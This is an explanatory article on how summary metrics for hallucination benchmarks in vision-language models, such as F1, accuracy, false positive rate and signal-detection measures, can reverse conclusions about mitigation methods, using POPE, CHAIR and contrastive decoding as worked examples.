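# How the Choice of Summary Metric Changes Conclusions About Hallucination Mitigation

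## What hallucination benchmarks count and how the counts become a score

In artificial intelligence research, a hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported by the image or text the model was given. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a source the user supplies, such as a document or picture. A chatbot that invents a court ruling makes a factuality error, while an image-captioning model that adds a bench to a photograph with no bench in it makes a faithfulness error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a faithfulness error with a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. A summary can also be faithful and still false, as it would be if the article had the year wrong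 and the summary repeated it. If the summary silently corrected the year, it would be true but unfaithful.

A mitigation method is any change to training, prompting or decoding meant to reduce hallucination. A prompting method can be as simple as an extra instruction to describe only what is visible. Decoding is the step where a model chooses the next word from the probabilities it has computed, and *Beyond Logits* (2026) presents a method that changes this step. Training methods change the model itself. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) had a vision-language model (one that takes in an image and a request and answers in text) write several descriptions of the same picture. A second model chose one that fitted the picture well and one that fitted it less well, and Nam and Jeong then trained the first model to favor the better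 kind.

Researchers judge such a method by comparing a score before and after applying it, but the choice of score can change whether the method seems worth adopting. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model often used in this literature, on similar pairs of better and worse descriptions. In their best run, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 53% to 36%. On a yes/no test of the same problem, however, the original model scored highest, at 84.18, compared with 83.87 to 83.91 for three trained versions.

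### Three kinds of test

The yes/no test in that study is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) built it from 500 photographs in COCO, a public image collection whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each picture. Each photograph has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. A full run therefore has 3,000 questions, and the right answer is "yes" for 1,500 and "no" for the other 1,500.

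POPE has three versions, which share the same "yes" questions and differ only in how they choose the absent objects, which determines how hard the questions are. The random version chooses them at random. The popular version uses the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection but missing from the picture. The adversarial version uses the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, so a desk with a keyboard and a laptop but no mouse would prompt a question about a mouse. POPE is still widely used. For example, *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) runs it on three image collections, for a total of 27,000 questions.

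Free-form description is the older format. The model receives an instruction such as "Provide a brief description of the given image", and a program then looks for objects in the text that are not in the picture. The standard score is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined in two variants:

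- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

A synonym list automatically maps words onto the 80 COCO objects ("player" becomes "person"), and a safeguard keeps a hot dog from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either COCO's labels or the human-written captions for the picture, because each source alone misses some objects. For instance, COCO labels only dining tables, while people writing captions also call a coffee table a table.

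An example from Rohrbach and colleagues shows how both variants are calculated. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model wrote that she was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and the only caption contains an error, so CHAIRs is 1.00. A second model wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone and scored zero on both. CIDEr, a standard captioning metric that compares a caption with human-written ones, ranked the two captions in the opposite order, with 0.87 for the one that mentioned a bench and 0.54 for the one that didn't.

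Li and colleagues designed POPE partly because they were dissatisfied with CHAIR. CHAIR needs hand-written rules to find the objects in a text, and its values changed considerably when they reworded the instruction. POPE uses yes/no questions, which avoid both problems but measure something narrower than what the model would have said unprompted.

Both of these formats test faithfulness to an image, while short factual questions test factuality, with no source to consult. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" is for abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer, such as "I don't know".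 A response that hedges can still be marked incorrect. This happens, for example, when a model is asked which Dutch player scored a certain World Cup goal and names the right man, but adds that it thinks a teammate may have scored too.

The three grades give two basic rates. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and attempted accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded). Developers still use the format. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives separate figures for a model's knowledge and for its behavior when it lacks that knowledge.

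### From answers to counts

Each answer to a yes/no test falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. POPE's positive class is "object present", so a hallucination is a false positive and an overlooked object is a false negative.

| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Object absent | false positive (FP): a hallucination | true negative (TN) |

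Every score in common use on POPE is some ratio of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning on POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Share of right answers overall |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of present objects that the model confirms |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
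| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of absent objects that the model says are there |
| Yes-rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Share of "yes" among all answers |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | Mean of the accuracy on present and on absent objects |

POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. CHAIRi also fits this scheme, as one minus precision over the objects a model mentions without being asked about them. SimpleQA fits less well because every question has a right answer and there is no negative class.

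The false positive rate is the most direct hallucination rate in the table, but Li and colleagues made F1 the main POPE metric, and later papers have mostly followed. *Beyond Logits*, for example, lists accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not the false positive rate. If there are equal numbers of present and absent objects, readers can still calculate it as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. On POPE, a true negative is a hallucination that could have happened and did not, so F1 reflects it only indirectly, through the absence of a false positive. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, make the related point that F1 changes when someone swaps the names of the two classes, even though the answers stay the same.

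Errors can arise before the counting starts, when a program decides whether the model said "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) examined one such program in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*. Language models write in tokens, which are fragments of text, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has several tokens for each answer, in upper or lower case and with or without a leading space. The program compared the model's scores for lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, but across 9,000 questions the model never produced either token and always wrote the capitalized forms with a leading space.

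On the adversarial version, this program turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". False positives rose from 182 to 842, taking the false positive rate from 12% to 56%. That would have been a collapse if the model had really given those answers, yet F1 fell only from 82.2 to 76.1. Jayakumar and Thilak also looked at six mitigation papers that report results for this model. Five of them claim adversarial gains smaller than the 6.1-point difference caused by the reading method alone. None of the six explains how it read the answers, so nobody can tell whether the problem affects their results, and Jayakumar and Thilak do not say that it does.

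### Three models, three winners

We now assume that the counts are correct. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated POPE's images and tested 17 open vision-language models on both the original and the corrected labels. The table shows results for three of the models on the original labels. Counts are averaged over POPE's random, popular and adversarial versions, and rates are in percent.

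| Model | TP | FP | TN | FN | F1 | Accuracy | False positive rate | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1402 | 216.7 | 1283.3 | 98 | **90.1** | 89.5 | 14.4 | 54.0 |
| Ovis2-8B | 1290 | 76 | 1424 | 210 | 90.0 | **90.5** | 5.1 | 45.5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 1195 | 40 | 1460 | 305 | 87.4 | 88.5 | **2.7** | 41.2 |

For InternVL2.5-26B, accuracy is (1402 + 1283.3) / 3000, or 89.5%, and the false positive rate is 216.7 / 1500, or 14.4%. The other rows are calculated the same way. Each bold figure is the best of all 17 models, not just these three. InternVL2.5-26B ranks first by F1, Ovis2-8B by accuracy, and PaliGemma2-3B by false positive rate. A developer who used F1 to find the model that hallucinates least would pick InternVL2.5-26B, which asserts absent objects more than five times as often as PaliGemma2-3B.

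The lead in F1 is also very small. Neuhaus and Hein average the F1 scores of the three versions, which gives 90.05 against 90.04 before rounding. Computing F1 once from the averaged counts instead puts Ovis2-8B ahead, 90.0 to 89.9. F1 arguably cannot separate these two models, even though one hallucinates almost three times as often as the other. Ovis2-8B has about 141 fewer false positives and 112 more false negatives, and these differences nearly cancel in F1.

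Swapping the classes, as Chicco and Jurman suggest, makes the arbitrariness clearer. With "object absent" as the positive class, the same averaged counts give an F1 of 90.9 for Ovis2-8B, 89.4 for PaliGemma2-3B and 89.1 for InternVL2.5-26B, which wins the official ranking but comes last of the three here.

A model's score and rank also depend on the version of the test. InternVL2.5-26B has 60 false positives on random POPE and 361 on adversarial POPE, so its false positive rate rises from 4% to 24%. Its true positives stay at 1,402 because the "yes" questions do not change. By F1, it ranks first of the 17 models on the random version and ninth on the adversarial one.

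These results don't make PaliGemma2-3B the best model, because it misses 305 of the 1,500 objects that are in the pictures, about one in five. A model that answered "no" to every question would have a false positive rate of zero but would be useless, so the false positive rate should be reported with recall.

### Discrimination and the threshold

Recall, the false positive rate and the yes-rate all decrease from the top of the table to the bottom, as would be expected if the models differed mainly in how readily they answer "yes". A model's answer depends on two separate properties. Discrimination is how well its internal evidence distinguishes present objects from absent ones, and the decision threshold is how much of that evidence it takes to produce a "yes". Lowering the threshold increases both true positives and false positives without changing discrimination.

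The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve shows the effects of discrimination and threshold separately. It needs a graded score for each question, such as the probability that the model gives to "yes". Each possible threshold on that score gives a recall and a false positive rate, and the curve plots recall against the false positive rate. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, call each point on the curve an operating point. Better discrimination bends the whole curve toward the top left corner, where recall is high and false positives are rare. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve.

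AUROC, the area under this curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models with the same AUROC can operate at very different thresholds, and the answers users see depend on the model's actual threshold. Accuracy and F1 describe a single operating point, but they combine discrimination with the model's readiness to answer "yes". *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that rates damage to buildings, warns that when a test contains many positive cases, answering "yes" more readily can raise recall, accuracy and an averaged form of F1 while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

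In Alqahtani and colleagues' results, the version with the best CHAIR scores had a lower F1 on POPE than the untrained model, even though it hallucinated slightly less there too. Over 1,500 questions of each kind, their published POPE percentages come to 127 false positives for the trained version and 133 for the untrained model. F1 fell because the trained version also confirmed fewer of the objects that were there, 1,175 compared with 1,187. A slightly higher threshold would produce this pattern, but so might chance, since there was one training run per version and the counts differ by a dozen answers at most. CHAIR fell much more, but the share of a picture's content that the model covered also fell, from 51.7% to 49.6% on a separate description benchmark. Neither set of numbers shows whether the method improved the model's discrimination or only moved the threshold, which is the most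 important thing to know about any method with a better hallucination score.

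## Yes-bias and the decision threshold in yes/no tests

Three of the five models in the original POPE study answered "yes" to almost every question. MultiModal-GPT, an open vision-language model from 2023, said yes to all 3,000 questions in the popular version and all 3,000 in the adversarial one. Its accuracy was 50% both times, which is chance level, yet Li and colleagues reported an F1 of 66.67%. The other two, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, said yes 95% to 99% of the time and had F1 scores between 66.8% and 68.7%.

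Newer models are less one-sided. The three in Neuhaus and Hein's study had yes-rates between 41% and 54%. But yes-bias still matters for judging mitigation methods, because a method can change a POPE score just by making a model more or less likely to answer yes.

### Why saying yes to everything gives an F1 of two thirds

A model that always answers yes has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives. Its recall is therefore 100% and its precision is 50%, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 66.7%.

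More generally, suppose a model ignores the picture and says yes with probability *p*. On a balanced test its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*). That is 50% for a coin flip, 64% for a model that says yes nine times out of ten, and 67% for one that always does. Its accuracy is 50% in every case. (With a different share of positive cases, the F1 values change too.)

If "object absent" is the positive class instead, the always-yes model has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. Chicco and Jurman pointed out that F1 depends on which class is called positive, and this is an extreme case.

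F1 scores on POPE should therefore be compared with 66.7, the score of a model that always answers yes, not with 50 or 0. MiniGPT-4, for example, had an F1 of 71.4 on the adversarial version, less than five points above that baseline, and it answered yes to half of the questions about absent objects.

Models with almost the same accuracy can have very different F1 scores. In another experiment, Li and colleagues rebuilt POPE with object labels from SEEM, an automatic image segmentation program. On the adversarial version, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 had accuracies of 62.5% and 61.9% but F1 scores of 72.0 and 62.7. InstructBLIP answered yes for 71% of the absent objects and MiniGPT-4 for 40%, so the model with the much higher F1 also hallucinated much more.

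Yes-bias also weakens one of the original arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the questions and found that F1 varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.78 compared with 3.22 for CHAIRi. But all four F1 scores were between 66.67 and 68.65, within two points of the score for always answering yes. F1 may have been stable only because LLaVA answered yes to most questions under every wording.

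### Measuring the bias directly

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu et al., 2023) proposed two measures of yes-bias. The benchmark has 1,129 handwritten yes/no questions about optical illusions, charts, maps and other images, many of them edited to change the right answer.

- Yes percentage difference = ("yes" answers − questions whose right answer is "yes") / all questions
- False positive ratio = wrong "yes" answers / all wrong answers

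If every answer is a clear yes or no, the difference equals (FP − FN) / total and the false positive ratio equals FP / (FP + FN). The ratio is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides by the number of absent cases instead of the number of errors. Guan and colleagues treat a difference near 0 and a ratio near 0.5 as signs of an unbiased model. The table shows some of their results, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

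| Model | Accuracy (%) | Yes percentage difference | False positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 65.3 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.9 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v1 | 43.9 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| InstructBLIP | 45.3 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.9 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| Random guessing | 46.0 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The neutral values of both measures depend on the class balance. "Yes" seems to be the right answer to only about 42% of the questions. Random guessing has no preference and answers "yes" to 50% of them, so its difference is 0.08 rather than 0. False positives make up more than half of its errors because most of the questions have "no" as the answer.

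A model with low bias can also be inaccurate. Gemini Pro Vision has the difference closest to zero in the table but the lowest accuracy. The difference shrinks as errors become rare, because it equals the error rate multiplied by (2 × false positive ratio − 1). A model that is right 98% of the time can't have a difference above 0.02, even if all its errors are "yes" answers.

InstructBLIP leans toward "no" here, but on POPE it answered "yes" to 55% to 69% of questions, when "yes" was correct for 50%. So yes-bias is not a fixed trait of a model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models judge texts, similarly concludes that the threshold depends on both the model and the prompt.

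*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used tests made of paired questions, which differ slightly in picture or wording so that one answer is "yes" and the other "no". Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. A model that always says yes scores 0, and random guessing scores 25% on average. LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes more than 90% of the time on three of the six tests, although "yes" was the correct answer to only about half the questions.

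Chan and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they redirected attention from the fixed text at the start of the prompt to the image and the question. Paired accuracy more than doubled on Winoground, a test with captions that use the same words in a different order. On MME, a more general benchmark, the yes-rate fell but performance did not improve. They found that such changes affect yes/no answers much more than other kinds of output, so a method that corrects yes-bias may do little for hallucinations in free-form descriptions.

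### Asking each question both ways

Another way to detect guessing is to ask the opposite question as well. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to negate each question, so that "Is there a chair?" might become "Is there no chair?". Symmetric accuracy is the share of question pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly.

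They proved that symmetric accuracy does not depend on the share of "yes" questions when a model is guessing, whereas plain accuracy usually does. The reasoning is short. Let *q* be the share of questions whose right answer is "yes", and let the model say yes with probability *p* without looking. Then:

- Accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)
- Symmetric accuracy = *p*(1 − *p*)

If a model guesses "yes" with probability *p*, its accuracy depends on *q*, the share of right answers that are "yes", unless *p* is exactly ½. When *q* is 80%, a model that always says "yes" is 80% accurate. Its score on pairs doesn't depend on *q*, because getting a pair right always takes one "yes" and one "no", in either order. The always-yes model therefore scores 0 on pairs, and no model that guesses each answer independently with the same *p* can score above 25%.

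Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of models on POPE depended on the metric. Cambrian-1 scored higher than LLaVA-NeXT on accuracy (0.887 vs. 0.879) but lower on symmetric accuracy (0.745 vs. 0.798). The theorem does not explain this reversal, because POPE is balanced and a guesser's accuracy on it is 50% for any value of *p*.

A more likely explanation is that some models handle negation badly. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.861 to 0.425, and it would be surprising if such a strong model had been guessing. English usage may also contribute, since people often say "no" to confirm a negative question ("No, there isn't"). Four annotators checked 100 question pairs from each dataset and agreed that all the negations were correct, but this shows only that the questions were valid, not that the models interpreted them as intended.

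This matters when judging a mitigation method by its symmetric accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on an expanded set of test cases, its symmetric accuracy on POPE rose from 0.180 to 0.711. Training on the original cases alone raised it to 0.189. But the expanded set included negated questions, so the model may have learned to answer those rather than to interpret images more accurately.

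Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, tested the benchmarks themselves by using negated questions as a parallel form, which in psychological testing is a second version of a test that should give the same people similar scores. They ran 20 versions of nine models on the original and negated questions and correlated the accuracies. For POPE the correlation was only 0.36, although repeating the original test gave 0.9996. AMBER-d, another yes/no benchmark, had almost the same two figures. For three benchmarks with free-form answers, the correlation between parallel forms was between 0.88 and 0.99.

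| Model on POPE | Accuracy, original | Yes-rate, original | Accuracy, negated | Yes-rate, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8% | 88.3% | 46.3% | 81.8% |
| Otter | 66.1% | 75.9% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |

Yan and colleagues blame response bias, a habit of saying yes or no regardless of the question. Three of the four models in the table show this habit, with similar yes-rates on questions with opposite answers. But response bias can't be the whole explanation. On a balanced test, a model that interpreted both forms correctly and had the same yes-bias on each would have about the same accuracy on each. Otter's accuracy fell by 20 points even though its yes-rate barely changed. Response bias and trouble with negation probably both contribute, and separating them requires a measure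 of discrimination that does not depend on the decision threshold.

### Two numbers from signal detection theory

Signal detection theory provides such a measure. It describes how the model's evidence for an object varies from question to question, even among pictures that all contain the object. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a bell curve when the object is absent and an equally wide one, centered at a higher value, when it is present.

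*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, or recall, and F is the false positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

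The formulas follow from the two curves. Suppose the "absent" curve is centered at 0, the "present" curve is centered at d′, and the threshold is at *t*. F is the share of the "absent" curve above the threshold, so z(F) = −*t*. H is the share of the "present" curve above it, so z(H) = d′ − *t*. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the curves. The criterion c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two centers, *t* − d′/2. The model leans toward yes when c is negative and toward no when c is positive.

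*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses these formulas to test whether models can recognize individual animals, equates a d′ of 1 with a balanced accuracy of 69%, a d′ of 2 with 84% and a d′ of 3 with 93%. These figures apply when the threshold is at the midpoint.

Otter's published results can be split into discrimination (d′) and bias (c). Because POPE is balanced, Otter's accuracy and yes-rate imply that it said yes to 92% of present objects and 60% of absent ones, so d′ was about 1.16 and c about −0.83. On the negated questions, its bias was almost the same (c = −0.86), but its discrimination disappeared. Its d′ was −0.28, which means that it said yes slightly more often when "yes" was wrong than when it was right.

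Accuracy can also hide a difference in how well models distinguish present from absent objects. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 had nearly equal accuracy on the SEEM version of POPE, but their d′ values work out to 1.21 and 0.61. InstructBLIP made the distinction much better. Its accuracy was lower than it could have been because it answered yes too readily. With thresholds at the midpoint, the theory predicts an accuracy of about 73% for InstructBLIP and 62% for MiniGPT-4.

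The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to replace the rate *x*/*n*, where *x* is the number of "yes" answers to *n* questions, with (*x* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1). MultiModal-GPT answers yes to every question on popular POPE. With the correction, it has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −3.4, which describe this behavior far better than its F1 of 67% does.

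Even so, d′ is unstable when hit or false-positive rates are close to 0% or 100%. On random POPE, MultiModal-GPT answered "no" to only one of 3,000 questions and happened to be right, which raises its d′ from 0 to 0.31. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in one of its experiments, where all the models had hit rates close to 100%. Differences in d′ therefore reflected only their false positives and could not separate discrimination from bias.

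### A worked example: CAST

Readers can calculate d′ and c from published counts to check whether a mitigation method did more than raise the threshold. Some methods may not have done more. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) attribute the POPE gains of one family of decoding methods partly to crudely shifting answers in one direction.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind POPE, provide enough data to check in *CAST*. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B pays more attention to an image when asked to describe it than when asked other questions. They measured the average difference between the two kinds of request in the output of the model's attention heads, the components that weigh the different parts of the input. Whenever the model answers a question, CAST adds this difference, multiplied by 1.5, to the output of the 100 most responsive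 heads, without retraining the model.

Their appendix gives confusion matrices for the popular split of POPE. The first four rows of the table are their counts, and the other rows are calculated from those counts using the formulas.

| | Baseline | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,360 | 1,277 |
| False negatives | 140 | 223 |
| False positives | 274 | 120 |
| True negatives | 1,226 | 1,380 |
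| Recall (H) | 90.7% | 85.1% |
| False positive rate (F) | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 88.6% |
| F1 | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Yes-rate | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| d′ | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| c | −0.21 | +0.18 |

For the baseline, z(H) is 1.32 and z(F) is −0.91. Their difference is 2.23, and the negative of half their sum is −0.21. With CAST, z(H) is 1.04 and z(F) is −1.41.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the metric. False positives fall by 56%, accuracy rises by 2.4 points and F1 by 1.4 points, while recall falls by 5.5 points. Li, Ye and colleagues say that CAST "substantially mitigates" the yes-bias. Measured by c, however, the model went from leaning toward yes to leaning almost as much toward no, so CAST reversed the bias more than it removed it.

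The rise in d′ suggests that CAST did more than move the threshold. If the baseline's threshold rose until its false positive rate was 8.0%, with d′ still at 2.23, z(H) would be 2.23 − 1.41 = 0.82, a recall of 79%. CAST's recall was 85%, which means it correctly identified about 86 more objects than the threshold shift alone would have. If the two runs are treated as independent, the difference in d′ is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

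### What if the curves are not equally wide?

That calculation assumes that the evidence varies as much for present objects as for absent ones. If it varies more for present objects, raising the threshold removes fewer hits, so a pure threshold shift looks better than the simple formula predicts.

If both curves are bell-shaped, plotting z(H) against z(F) as the threshold varies gives a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope is the width of the "absent" curve divided by the width of the "present" curve, so equal widths give a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models answered factual questions without images, and the evidence was the probability they gave to their own answers, so the slopes are only a rough guide to LLaVA on POPE.

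The next table shows the recall the baseline would have if only its threshold were changed to match CAST's false positive rate. It includes the random version of POPE, for which Li, Ye and colleagues also give the counts. On that version, CAST reduced false positives from 197 to 83 and true positives from 1,340 to 1,290.

| z-ROC slope | Predicted recall, popular | Predicted recall, random |
|---|---|---|
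| 1.00 (equal widths) | 79.4% | 77.9% |
| 0.84 | 81.6% | 80.1% |
| 0.60 | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| 0.52 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Observed with CAST | 85.1% | 86.0% |

At a slope of 0.6, the gain on the popular version is only about eight objects out of 1,500. Below about 0.56, CAST does slightly worse than a threshold shift would. The random version is more favorable to CAST, because the observed recall exceeds the prediction at every slope in the measured range. The gain there would vanish only at a slope of about 0.35.

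Eight objects is also less than the noise in the data. POPE's versions share the same "yes" questions, so a model that always answers a question the same way should have the same number of true positives on both. But the baseline's count differs by 20 (1,360 and 1,340), and CAST's differs by 13 (1,277 and 1,290). The counts suggest a real improvement in discrimination, but we can't tell from them how large it is.

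A full ROC curve would settle whether CAST improved discrimination. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an open model, so researchers can record the probabilities it gives on every question to the tokens it actually uses for "yes" and "no". They could then raise the baseline's threshold until its false positive rate is 8.0% and read off its recall, without assuming anything about the shape of the curves. If that recall is well below 85%, CAST has improved discrimination on the popular version.

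### Two baselines for one model

Another difficulty with this example is that the main results in *CAST* use a different baseline for the same model on the same version of POPE, with an accuracy of 81.88% and an F1 of 80.06%. On a balanced test, these two numbers determine the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, because H − F = 2 × accuracy − 1 and F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F).

| Popular POPE | Recall | False positive rate | Yes-rate | d′ | c |
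|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, main results | 73% | 9.0% | 41% | 1.95 | +0.37 |
| Baseline, confusion matrix | 91% | 18.3% | 54% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| CAST, main results | 85% | 8.6% | 47% | 2.41 | +0.16 |
| CAST, confusion matrix | 85% | 8.0% | 47% | 2.45 | +0.18 |

The two sets of CAST results agree closely, but the baseline says yes too rarely in the main results and too often in the confusion matrix. In the main results, CAST makes the model say yes more often and raises accuracy by 6.4 points, almost entirely by finding more of the objects that are present. False positives fall by only 4%, from about 135 to 129, compared with 56% in the confusion matrix.

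Part of the difference may come from how the model generated its answers. The main results use COCO images and direct sampling, which picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Li, Ye and colleagues do not state the image source, prompt or decoding method for the confusion matrices, so the cause is unclear. Both comparisons suggest that CAST improved discrimination, at least if the two curves are equally wide. But they differ on whether CAST made the model more or less willing to say yes, and on whether it removed more than half of the hallucinations or almost none.

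## A case study of contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs a model twice for each word it writes, once on the real input and once on a deliberately degraded version, and favors the words whose probability drops most when the input is degraded. It needs no retraining, and researchers have produced many variants for vision-language models. Yin and colleagues criticized these methods for shifting answers in one direction. Their paper and a 2026 follow-up tested that criticism with several kinds of control.

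### Two passes and a subtraction

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Contrastive decoding combines the logits from the two passes:

- Contrastive logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × degraded logit

The strength α is usually 1. The result equals the normal logit plus α times the difference between the two passes.

Contrastive decoding is based on the idea that a model given an unclear picture relies more on associations it learned in training. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed a model a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise to the picture, the model became less likely to answer "black" and more likely to give the usual colors, yellow and green. Subtracting the model's output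 for the noisy picture should remove the effect of these associations and leave what the model took from the original picture.

Three methods dominate the literature, and they differ in what they degrade:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from Leng and colleagues, adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but puts a misleading role before the question, such as "You are a confused object detector".
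- Self-introspective decoding (SID) changes neither input. After the early layers, it keeps only a few of the image tokens that received little attention and drops the rest.

In a yes/no test, the answer depends on the margin, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". When α is 1, the contrastive margin is twice the normal margin minus the degraded one. Suppose a picture shows a desk without a mouse, and the normal margin is −0.5, a weak "no". If noise makes the model guess that a desk has a mouse, the degraded margin might be +1. The contrastive margin is then −2, a firmer "no", as intended. But noise can also hide things, and the degraded margin might then be −2. In that case the contrastive margin is +1, a wrong "yes", and the method has created a hallucination.

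Subtraction can also promote absurd words that were unlikely in both passes. All three methods therefore use an adaptive plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose probability in the normal pass is less than β times that of the most likely token, where β is usually 0.1. The constraint uses only the normal pass, so any benefit from it does not come from the contrast.

### The original gains

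Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points and improved results on MME by 18%. They tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL on images from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, and averaged five runs. Their baseline was direct sampling, not greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token.

VCD can raise F1 while increasing hallucination. *Beyond Logits* includes a rerun of VCD with LLaVA-1.5 on adversarial COCO questions, in which F1 rose from 77.6 to 79.4 and recall rose from 72.7% to 86.4%, but accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. Together, accuracy and recall imply that the false positive rate rose from about 15% to 32%, so the model said that absent objects were present about twice as often.

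### More "yes" answers, whatever the picture

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with greedy decoding, which removes sampling randomness from both sides. The table shows two of their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They published accuracy and yes-rate. Since the test is balanced, recall is accuracy + yes-rate − 50, and the false positive rate is yes-rate − accuracy + 50 (all in percent).

| | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Recall | False positive rate |
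|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

VCD made the model answer yes more often in both cases. On COCO, the model had been answering yes too rarely, so the extra "yes" answers were mostly right and accuracy rose. On GQA, it was already answering yes too often, and accuracy fell. The false positive rate rose in both cases, and it more than tripled on COCO even though accuracy improved there.

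This pattern is close to a pure threshold shift. Discrimination, measured by d′, fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 on COCO and barely changed on GQA.

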